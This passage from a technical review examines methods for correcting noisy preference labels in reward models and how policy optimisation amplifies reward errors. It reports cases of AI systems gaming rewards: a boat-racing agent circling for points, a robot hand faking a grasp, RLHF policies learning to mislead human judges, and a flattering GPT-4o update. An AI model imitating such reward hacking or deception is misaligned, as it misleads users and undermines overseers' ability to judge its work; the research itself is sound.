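All methods in the main table started from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an existing reward model. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which Pan and colleagues cite as the model's source, lists HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF among its training data. In a version of this mixture described in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), the three datasets contribute 404,030 of about 796,000 comparisons, or just over half. If the model learned from the same mixture, it had already seen uncorrupted preferences for many of the answers in the experiment, possibly including test answers. A method that compares embeddings would then find wrong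 labels more easily than with new data.

Another experiment partly addresses this concern. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Pan and colleagues replaced the reward model with four general language models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Uncorrected training gave an R² between 0.611 and 0.673, and CleanRM raised it to between 0.764 and 0.808. CleanRM's lead over TrainRef was only 0.010 to 0.017, about half the lead in the main table. It therefore seems fairly certain that correcting the labels helps, but less certain that CleanRM is better than the best competing method.

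The simulated noise also favours the method. A reward model's predictions determined the flip rates, and CleanRM estimates those rates with a network of similar design. Similar answers therefore have similar flip rates, as the matching requires. But errors caused by fatigue or misclicks can't be detected from an answer's text, so a network given only the text can't predict them.

The size of the gains also depends on how the noise is simulated. In a separate paper, Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on the same three datasets with the same starting model but simulated the noise differently. On HelpSteer, uncorrected training reached an R² of 0.087 in their tests, compared with −0.187 in the CleanRM tests. SelectiveRM scored about the same in both (0.308 and 0.286), so its apparent gain over uncorrected training was more than twice as large in the CleanRM tests.

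The trusted labels are labels that the experimenters left uncorrupted, and no expert checked them. UltraFeedback's scores, for example, come from GPT-4, so any preference GPT-4 has for long answers would appear in the noisy, trusted and test labels alike. A high R² shows that a method can remove the added noise and recover the dataset's original labels, including any bias in them.

Pan and colleagues report results only for ratings of single answers and leave comparisons to future work, although most preference datasets consist of comparisons. Extending the method would require embeddings of answer pairs, and trusted pairs whose answers differ in ways similar to those in each noisy pair.

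### Policies trained on the corrected rewards

Pan and colleagues also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two policies, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the policies with three collections of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of responses that an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, classed as safe.

| Reward model | Qwen3: HarmBench | Qwen3: FFT | Qwen3: DAN | Llama: HarmBench | Llama: FFT | Llama: DAN |
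|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5 | 28.7 | 59.5 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 46.3 |
| SelectiveRM | 72.7 | 43.2 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 54.4 | 53.1 |
| TrainRef | 74.9 | 44.3 | 67.8 | 66.7 | 55.9 | 54.0 |
| CleanRM | 79.4 | 51.5 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 58.2 | 57.5 |

The gains over uncorrected training are large, from 11 to 23 percentage points. In all six columns, the reward models rank in the same order as they do by R² on PKU-SafeRLHF. This suggests that a more accurate reward model produces a safer policy, though such a regular pattern is surprising for single training runs, since SelectiveRM and TrainRef, for example, differ by only 0.002 in R².

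The judge's instructions count any refusal as safe, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%. The experiment doesn't measure whether the policies still answered harmless questions. It also gives no scores from before training, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is improvement and how much is damage from the uncorrected reward.

Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 updates because this was enough to change the policies' behaviour without causing overoptimisation. The results therefore apply to light training, in which a policy has little opportunity to find answers that the reward model scores too highly.

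The gains were much smaller in the earlier SelectiveRM tests. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, Pan and colleagues measured a HarmBench safety score of 72.7% without correction and 74.5% with SelectiveRM. With Llama 2, the uncorrected score was already 95.3%, which left little room for improvement, and the score with SelectiveRM was 96.5%.

### Corrections without trusted labels

SelectiveRM uses no trusted labels but comes close to the best trusted-set methods in the main table, so it is unclear how much the trusted labels add. It also uses optimal transport, but it matches recorded labels to the reward model's own predictions for similar answers. It has to match only a chosen share of the labels, so it leaves out the worst-fitting matches, which tend to involve labels that contradict those predictions.

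The best share to keep is roughly one minus the noise rate, which the developer has to estimate, possibly with a small random audit. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may fail when wrong labels resemble a consistent preference, such as a shared taste for flattery.

FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, predicts the probability that each comparison's label was flipped. It bases this on the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the policy's implicit rewards for them are. After a warm-up phase for the model that predicts flips, training alternates between that model and the policy. When 40% of the UltraFeedback comparisons were flipped, a small policy trained with FA-DPO picked the better answer in 70.8% of test pairs, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 47.7% for rDPO, which uses one flip rate for all pairs.

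The simulation favoured FA-DPO because both used the same type of formula. The simulation flipped a pair whenever its formula, based on length, wording and reward features, gave a value above 0.8, and FA-DPO used its own formula to estimate flip rates. The experimenters limited FA-DPO to the length features so that the two formulas would not fully match, but its estimates still had a correlation of 0.935 with the simulated rates. On UltraFeedback without added flips, FA-DPO's accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 68.2% for DPO, but an AI judge preferred each policy's answers to the starting model's at about the same rate.

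*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and training the policy, with less weight on doubtful labels. Adding it to four existing training methods generally improved them, with win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark up to 7.0% higher. In theory, it recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated. A bias shared by annotators would violate that condition, because the model would learn the bias and treat it as reliable.

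### Finding biased comparisons

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether trusted comparisons can expose shared biases. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favour flattering answers, as scored by two AI models. They then calculated how much each training label raised the reward model's loss on a trusted set and flagged the labels that raised it most.

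Computing influence functions for language models takes a lot of time and memory because each training example has a gradient with 42 million entries. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient to about 65,000 entries, reducing its size from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, the calculation took about 11 hours instead of 29.

The table compares the influence scores with a simpler method that flags labels with a low probability under the reward model. The first two rows show the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

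| | Length bias | Flattery bias |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, influence scores | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| AUC, low model probability | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Unflipped labels flagged when catching 80% of flips | 34% | 51% |
| Resulting precision | 14% | 6% |

Influence scores clearly rank the labels better, but they aren't accurate enough for automatic repair. To catch 80% of the length flips, a developer would have to flag about 5,500 labels, of which only about 790 were flipped. For flattery, precision is 6%, barely above the 4% expected from random selection. These figures somewhat understate the method's value, since some of the unflipped labels were wrong in the original data.

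The trusted sets came from existing labels, too. For length bias, Min and colleagues took HH-RLHF's validation comparisons and kept the 2,629 in which the annotator had chosen the shorter answer. For flattery, they kept the 171 in which the chosen answer had the lower flattery score. Nobody verified these labels individually. The selection rule made the sets useful, and it required the researchers to know in advance which bias they were looking for.

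The opposite selection, a trusted set in which the longer answer always won, lowered the AUC for length bias to 0.202, so the method ranked the biased labels as more helpful than the others. When the trusted set was 145 comparisons from another dataset, HelpSteer2, and the shorter answer won in each, the AUC was 0.620. A trusted set for this method therefore has to contain comparisons that contradict the bias and also resemble the training data.

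Min and colleagues also searched the original HH-RLHF labels, without adding any flips. Four annotators, including two study authors, judged the flagged comparisons without seeing the recorded choices.

| Comparisons checked | Recorded choice wrong | Recorded choice right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 for length bias | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Top 100 for flattery bias | 55 | 36 | 9 |
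| Random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is the study's best evidence because the errors occurred naturally. For length bias, a reviewer checking the top of the list finds errors more than three times as often as one checking at random. But automatically reversing all 100 labels would correct 47 and make 38 wrong, a net gain of only nine.

Retraining gave a less encouraging result. In the length experiment, reversing the most suspect 9.84% of labels and retraining raised overall accuracy from 47% to 49%, weighted by the number of pairs. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on pairs where the shorter answer had won, but these pairs were also used to choose which labels to reverse. It fell from 44.9% to 38.1% on pairs where the longer answer had won. Training on the labels without the artificial flips also gave 49% overall, so none of these reward models did better than guessing overall.

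In the flattery experiment, reversing 6.26% of labels raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on the 171 trusted pairs and lowered it from 74.0% to 68.0% on 150 pairs where the more flattering answer was preferred. Combined accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, but the trusted pairs, which made up more than half of the test pairs, had again been used to guide the correction.

Trusted comparisons can also be used to correct the person who labels the data. Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a non-expert who agreed on every answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but gave these qualities different weights. The non-expert labelled 8,218 pairs and the expert 432. The researchers used influence scores based on the expert's pairs to split the non-expert's labels into a more harmful and a less harmful half, then used a simple classifier to calculate new weights from the difference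 between the halves. Relabelling with these weights increased agreement with the expert by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. Correcting only four weights was enough because the simulated labellers disagreed about nothing else.

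## What happens when a policy is trained on the corrected reward

A policy produces its own training examples, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common whether or not their scores are correct. The few errors that a correction misses can therefore do far more damage than they would in a classifier. A classifier has no influence over the examples it receives, so an error rate of 1% on test data usually stays close to 1% in use.

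### How optimisation selects errors

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of answers accurately but scores the other 1%, which are all bad, above every good answer. The chance that 100 answers include none of these errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so best-of-100 selects a bad answer about 63% of the time.

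| Wrongly top-scored answers | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The second row shows a correction that removes nine in ten errors. It helps a lot at n = 100, but sampling ten times as many answers cancels the benefit.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy further from its starting point than best-of-n can. Researchers measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats. A policy that produces only answers from the faulty 1% has moved log 100, or 4.6 nats. If the faulty share is 0.1%, it has moved 6.9 nats. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained small language models until they were more than 200 nats from their starting points.

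Real errors seldom outscore every good answer. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Right answers usually have the higher average score. If the scores of wrong answers vary more, however, the best of them eventually overtakes the best right answer. For normally distributed scores, this happens at roughly

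n* = exp[(m₁ − m₂)² / (2(s₂ − s₁)²)],

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation for right answers, and m₂ and s₂ are those for wrong answers. Suppose the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5. The crossover comes at about n = 7. If a correction lowers the larger standard deviation to 1.25, the crossover moves to about 3,000. The chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one rises only from 71% to 73%. The formula is rough, especially for small n, but it shows that ordinary accuracy can barely register a change that matters greatly under optimisation.

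Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, best-of-n accuracy rose with n and then fell. Label noise can make the decline start at a smaller n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and others in which best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16 when 25% of the labels were noisy.

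### Overoptimisation with correct labels

Even if every label is repaired, optimising a policy too far against the reward model can make its answers worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score, so by this standard the data contained no errors. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised policies against them. As optimisation continued, the policies' answers kept scoring higher on the smaller models, but their gold score rose at first and then fell.

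With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

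They attribute the pattern to two main effects. The first is that training selects for noise as well as quality. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise of equal variance, each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality on average. Under standard assumptions about the noise, this slows improvement but never reverses it. The fall comes mainly from the second effect, which is that the policy produces answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher even where extra length no longer helps. Correcting labels can reduce the noise, but it adds no information about kinds of answers that appear in neither the noisy set nor the trusted set.

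The same divergence appears with newer forms of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which scores answers against written criteria, a medical model's true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its training score kept rising to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's training reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar degradation with DPO, which has no separate reward model. CleanRM trained its policy for 20 updates, which was too few to test for this.

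### The corrupt-reward decision problem

Everitt and colleagues give a general description of learning from a reward that may be wrong. An agent moves between states by taking actions. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

observed reward = C(s, R(s)),

where C is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. Their examples include a boat-racing game in which an AI circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. In the lagoon, C turns a true reward of zero into a high observed one. They measure performance by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for that environment.

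Without assumptions about the corruption function C, no agent can reliably do well. Any environment with true reward R(s) has a mirror image with true reward 1 − R(s) and a corruption function that first reverses the reward and then applies C. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so a high reward in one means a low reward in the other. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. Noisy comparisons are ambiguous in the same way.

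An agent can perform badly even when few states have corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which at most two states are corrupt and most states have a high true reward. An agent that maximises observed reward can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, it loses 0.99 of a possible 1 per step. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward can do equally badly, because it also settles on one state, which may be corrupt.

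In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check an inflated reward against. Richer feedback can help by giving the agent information about a state's reward from outside that state. Suppose a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. A person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless, and the water would not affect that message.

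Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward if at most q states are corrupt and it can get feedback about every state from either

- at least one state known to be safe, or
- more than 2q different states, so that the majority must be right.

With one corrupt state, three sources of feedback are enough. One of the paper's examples of such feedback is an occasional, careful human evaluation in a safe place such as the laboratory, which is similar to a trusted set. The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent receives the feedback, not on which state the feedback concerns. A mistaken belief shared by all the evaluators would break this assumption.

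### Where to collect trusted labels

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a state is the situation that an answer creates, including its effect on the reader. A user who clicks thumbs-up after a flattering answer is judging it while under its influence, and a second opinion from someone under the same influence may repeat the error. Trusted labels should therefore come from outside that situation as far as possible, for example from a reviewer who checks the answer's claims against a source or runs the program it contains.

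The trusted feedback also needs to cover the answers that optimisation favours. In the earlier example, an audit of 500 random answers would find about five that were wrongly given the top score, while an audit of 500 best-of-100 winners would find about 317. The developer still needs the random sample to estimate the overall flip rate, but can use the winners to measure how much error remains among the answers where it does the most damage.

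If checking the winners is impractical, the developer can optimise less strongly. Quantilisation, which Everitt and colleagues analyse, picks at random from the high-scoring options instead of taking the top one. In the example, choosing randomly from the top ten of 100 answers would select an error about 10% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the top answer. The drawback is that the good answers it selects also come from anywhere in the top ten instead of the very top. Quantilisation's average regret is at most 0.06 if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, high-reward states are plentiful, and the agent can stay in any state it chooses.

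Experiments with softer selection moderately support it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found softer selection useful at large n, where best-of-n is more likely to pick an overrated answer. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that no single degree of softness was best for both safety and task performance under every type of error.

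### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues apply loss correction during policy training. They build on Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy generates several answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A variant called Dr.GRPO leaves out the division.

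When rewards are flipped at rate μ for right answers and ν for wrong ones, right answers receive an average reward of 1 − μ and wrong answers receive ν. For the reward model for programs described earlier (μ = 0.23, ν = 0.53), these averages are 0.77 and 0.53. In a group where half the answers are right, subtracting the group average leaves +0.12 for right answers and −0.12 for wrong ones, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 under perfect rewards. Comparing answers within a group therefore removes the reward model's overall upward bias and preserves the direction of learning, but the signal is less than a quarter as strong as it should be.

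Training also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that a policy trained on noisy rewards improves on its starting point but settles at a lower accuracy than with clean rewards, because noise weakens the reward but not the penalty. They correct the rewards with the same formula as CleanRM, subtracting ν and dividing by 1 − μ − ν.

The method needs trusted labels to estimate the two rates, μ and ν. For GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, they set aside 20% of the training problems and used them to produce 747 right and 747 wrong answers. The remaining problems need no verified answers. Their theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the estimate of 1 − μ − ν is within about 0.11 of the true value. For the noisier of the two mathematics reward models, this is a relative error of up to 24%.

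The table gives the percentage of test problems that policies trained with Dr.GRPO solved.

| Task and reward model | Policy | No correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5 | 59.2 |
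| Programming, RM-Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| Programming, RM-Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6 | 8.7 |

Every result improved, by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming, but it is less clear that removing noise caused the improvement. The experiments use one pair of rates for all prompts, and subtracting the group average already cancels the correction's constant offset. With Dr.GRPO, the correction therefore multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/(1 − μ − ν). This cannot change which answers training favours, only the reward's weight relative to the penalty. A weaker penalty with larger training steps should have the same effect, so uncorrected training with those settings would be a useful comparison.

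A test with artificially flipped rewards supports the same conclusion. Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards and 65.7% with perfect ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, which limits overfitting. Alternatively, the standard settings may have trained this model too weakly, and multiplying the advantages may have compensated.

The results for ordinary GRPO suggest that chance also affects accuracy. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any correction of this form, so using the formula alone should leave training unchanged. Yet in one test, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. El Mansouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the standard deviation needs correcting too, and accuracy reached 79.1% when they corrected it. But the first two runs should have been equivalent, so the 3.7-point gap between them is probably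 random variation. Two of the four mathematics gains in the table are smaller than this gap.

The method also assumes that the chance of a flipped reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, but some AI judges accept wrong solutions that contain a phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step". Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and the reward model accepts the two with the phrase. Those two get an advantage of 0.75 and the other six get −0.25, so the policy learns to use the phrase. With the programming reward model's flip rates, the correction would multiply both advantages by 4.2, and the policy would learn to use the phrase faster.

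### Answers that the trusted set does not cover

As the policy picks up such habits, flip rates measured before training go out of date. Suppose people wrongly approve 20% of bad answers and reject 10% of good ones when the developer collects the trusted set. The correction then gives bad answers an average reward of 0 and good ones an average of 1. If training raises the approval rate for bad answers to 44%, the old correction gives them an average of (0.44 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 0.34. Bad answers get higher average rewards the more often they mislead people.

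A trusted set made from old answers can't reveal this change. It may also miss weaknesses in the reward model that were harmless before training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If few of the original answers contain apologies, a random audit will barely detect the problem, but a policy can learn to apologise in every answer.

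Human judgement can get worse in the same way. Gao and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) measured a similar effect in language models. People had a few minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the policies more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

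The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is later evidence from a widely used product. OpenAI had tested its changes to user feedback, memory and training data separately, and each had looked beneficial. The combined model did well in automated tests, but no test before release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in its trial liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

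The expert testers came closest to providing a trusted set. There were few of them, and they judged the behaviour of the new model from its own answers instead of seeking advice for themselves. The much larger trial measured users' approval, which the update was partly designed to increase. However, the testers had not been asked to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gives no error rates for either group, so the case shows that the larger sample misled the company, but not how well a formal audit would have done.

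### Refreshing the trusted set

One remedy is to collect new labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of dividing training into k rounds and fitting a new reward model on fresh feedback in each. If α and β stay constant and the distances covered in each round sum to d, the final gold score rises by βd log k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The α term does not change, so refreshing the reward model does not reduce the loss from selecting for noise.

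Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds, each with new answers to 1,000 instructions. A large reward model again replaced human judges. In the first round, the true score fell below its starting level at distances beyond about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at large distances. The best results came from keeping all earlier comparisons and restarting the policy from its original version each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

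Keeping all the comparisons also gives the last reward model four times as much data as the first, which could explain part of the improvement. But reward models trained on only the newest comparisons also avoided the collapse, so current examples seem to help even without more data. Timing matters too, because policies that continued training from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with a new reward model.

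These experiments refreshed the whole training set rather than a small trusted set, and the simulated judge's standards never changed. The results support collecting labels on current outputs, but they don't show that a few hundred verified labels per round would be enough. A developer could use such labels to re-estimate the flip rates and check whether verified quality still rises with the reward. If it doesn't, the developer can stop training and return to an earlier version of the policy.

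The expert time needed grows with the number of rounds. If an expert needs ten minutes per label, 500 labels take about 83 hours, and four such rounds take more than 330. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that human feedback is too expensive to collect in real time while training samples huge numbers of responses, so each round has to rely on a reward model that is already slightly out of date. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model continuously from the policy's internal states. This can help the reward model follow changes in the policy, but internal states cannot replace an outside judgement of whether an answer is good.

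## How large the trusted set must be

The number of verified labels a developer needs depends on what the labels are for. A dozen may be enough to choose between two finished reward models, and a few hundred can measure an average flip rate. Measuring a separate rate for each of forty topics takes more than ten thousand. At ten minutes of expert time per label, one person could verify a dozen labels in an afternoon but would need about a year to verify ten thousand.

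### Measuring flip rates

The simplest job is to estimate one flip rate from re-labelled examples. If an expert checks n randomly chosen labels and the true flip rate is p, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / margin)².

For a flip rate of 25% and a margin of 5 points, this is 0.1875 × 39.2², or about 290. The formula doesn't include the size of the noisy set, so 290 labels are enough whether that set has ten thousand comparisons or ten million. The table gives the number of labels needed for this and some harder tasks, all with 95% probability.

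| Job | Verified labels |
|---|---|
| One flip rate near 25%, to within 5 points | 290 |
| The same rate, to within 2 points | 1,800 |
| Forty separate rates, each to within 5 points | 11,500 |
| Forty separate rates, all to within 5 points at once | 31,000 |
| At least one case of a corruption present in 0.5% of labels | 600 |
| At least ten cases of it | 3,100 |

The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of n, so a precise estimate needs a large sample. Loss correction magnifies errors in the estimated flip rate more as that rate approaches one half, so the noisiest data need the tightest margin. In the third row, each of the forty estimates has a 5% chance of missing by more than 5 points, so about two of them will. The sample size in the fourth row avoids this problem but is nearly three times as large.

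If corruption affects 0.5% of labels, the chance that n random labels include no case of it is 0.995ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about n = 600. But one case is seldom enough to recognise the problem. If the overall flip rate is 25%, those 600 labels contain about 150 errors, and the expert would have to notice that one of them has a different cause. The expert is more likely to see a pattern in ten cases.

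A random audit is also an inefficient way to measure errors in a small group. If 1% of the comparisons concern medicine, the expert would have to check about 29,000 random labels to reach 290 medical ones. Sampling only from the medical comparisons would take 290 checks, but the developer has to suspect that group beforehand. With 290 labels in each of two groups, the difference between their flip rates has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the audit could miss a smaller difference.

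CleanRM needs far fewer labels than separate audits, but only because it assumes that similar answers have similar flip rates. Where that assumption fails, the numbers in the table apply.

### Choosing from a short list

The trusted set can be much smaller if the noisy data have already narrowed the possibilities. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied an extreme case in which a fraction α of the data comes from the source of interest and the rest can be anything, including data an adversary designed after seeing the data from that source. When the learner also has a few verified points from the source of interest, they call the problem semi-verified learning.

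Suppose 40% of annotators judge answers by accuracy and 60% by length. A developer may be able to derive two candidate reward models from their comparisons, one for each standard, but can't tell from the comparisons alone which group to trust. One verified comparison in which the shorter answer is the accurate one is enough to decide. If the two models agree on 80% of comparisons, the developer needs to verify 14 random ones for a 95% chance of including a disagreement, but only one if they pick a comparison on which the models are known to disagree.

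If the untrusted data yield m candidates, Charikar and colleagues expect on the order of log m verified points to be enough to pick a good one. The number grows logarithmically because checking the candidates against each verified point can eliminate a share of those remaining. If every wrong candidate has a 50% chance of failing each check, nine checks leave an average of 0.04 wrong candidates from a list of 20, and fifteen checks leave about as few from a list of 1,000. Picking a good candidate would take far more checks if the candidates differed on only 1% of examples or if the verified labels were noisy.

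The theory also limits the length of the list. If only a tenth of the data is good, an adversary can fill the rest with nine equally convincing fakes, so the list needs about 1/α entries. Charikar and colleagues prove that a list not much longer than this can contain a good answer, with an error that grows roughly as 1/√α. The proof has two main conditions:

- The loss on each example must curve upwards at no less than a fixed rate (strong convexity), so that each has one clear minimum.
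- The gradients of the good examples must not vary too much in any one direction. Otherwise, bad data could hide among them.

Estimating an average meets these conditions if the good data has limited variance and there are at least d/α points, where d is the number of dimensions. When at least 51% of the data is good, one candidate is enough and no verified points are needed.

Without strong convexity, the method returns a small region of possible answers instead of a list. For some losses that depend on a weighted sum of an example's features, a single verified point can then be enough to pick a good answer from the region with high probability. The guaranteed error is proportional to 1/√α, where α is the fraction of the data that is good. Searching the full space would make it proportional to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. With α = 1/4 and d = 10,000, these factors are 2 and 100.

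The guarantee is almost uninformative for the case closest to a reward model. A linear reward model trained on Bradley–Terry comparisons uses the same logistic loss as linear classification, for which the guarantee is a constant divided by √α. Charikar and colleagues call this guarantee "essentially vacuous" because a model that has learned nothing can already satisfy it. For example, a reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. The theory does not cover neural reward models, since their losses are not convex.

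### Verified items and unreliable raters

Crowdsourced ratings have more structure, because each rater judges several items. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider n items that are each good or bad. Each rater judges r random items, and a fraction α of the raters are reliable, with an independent error rate of p per item. The other raters can collude. The learner can recover nearly all the correct labels from a fixed number of verified items, however large n is, provided that

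α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r.

If raters judge ten items each and the reliable ones make no mistakes, one reliable rater in 1,024 is enough. With an error rate of 10%, the threshold is about one in 357.

Ten items can be labeled good or bad in 1,024 ways. Above the threshold, more than 1/1,024 of the raters who judged those ten items always give the correct pattern, so the learner can rule out every pattern given by a smaller share. Repeating this for every set of ten leaves only a few clusters of similar solutions, and the learner uses the verified items to choose one. In the simplest case, the learner can tell from the ratings that all items have the same label, but needs one verified item to tell whether that label is good or bad.

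This extreme tolerance requires roughly n^r raters for n items and r ratings per rater. Even with 1,000 items and two ratings each, that is about a million people. An earlier result by Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), which Meister and Valiant summarise, needs only about as many raters as items but far more ratings from each. The number of ratings per rater doesn't depend on n but grows as 1/(ε⁴α³), where ε is the permitted share of errors, so halving ε multiplies it by 16.

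Typical preference datasets are far from either setting, since each comparison usually gets only a few judgements. Still, the theory shows that a verified set can do more than measure errors. In Meister and Valiant's main example, the unusual group is full-time students, whom a market survey doesn't identify. A few verified student opinions are enough to extract the group's preferences from the mixed responses. Similarly, whoever supplies the trusted labels for a reward model may determine whose preferences it learns.

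### Results by trusted-set size

Hendrycks and colleagues tested Gold Loss Correction with very small trusted sets on SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits. The standard SVHN training set has 73,257 images, so the trusted shares below correspond to about 70, 730 and 3,700 labels. The figures are areas under the error curve, so lower is better.

| Noise | Trusted share | Trusted labels alone | No correction | Gold Loss Correction |
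|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 80.4 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Uniform | 1% | 79.7 | 25.5 | 28.1 |
| Uniform | 5% | 24.3 | 25.5 | 2.8 |
| Flip | 0.1% | 80.4 | 51.0 | 19.4 |
| Flip | 1% | 79.7 | 51.0 | 21.7 |
| Flip | 5% | 24.3 | 51.0 | 2.2 |

With flip noise, about seven labels per digit removed more than half of the error. Ten times as many labels gave slightly worse results with both kinds of noise, which suggests that chance plays a large part. The improvement from 1% to 5% is real but hard to attribute to better flip rates, because 730 labels already provide about 73 for each digit. The baseline is also suspiciously weak. Its 80% error is about what a network would get by always guessing the most common digit, so the baseline network apparently learned nothing from 730 correct labels.

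Their tests on film reviews are closer to preference data, because each review is labelled either positive or negative. SST contains single sentences, and IMDB contains full reviews. With two labels, uniform noise produces flip rates from 0 to 50%, and the table gives the area under the error curve over that range.

| Data | Trusted labels | Trusted labels alone | No correction | Gold Loss Correction |
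|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 389 | 45.4 | 27.5 | 24.2 |
| SST | 778 | 35.2 | 27.2 | 23.5 |
| SST | 1,946 | 26.1 | 26.5 | 21.7 |
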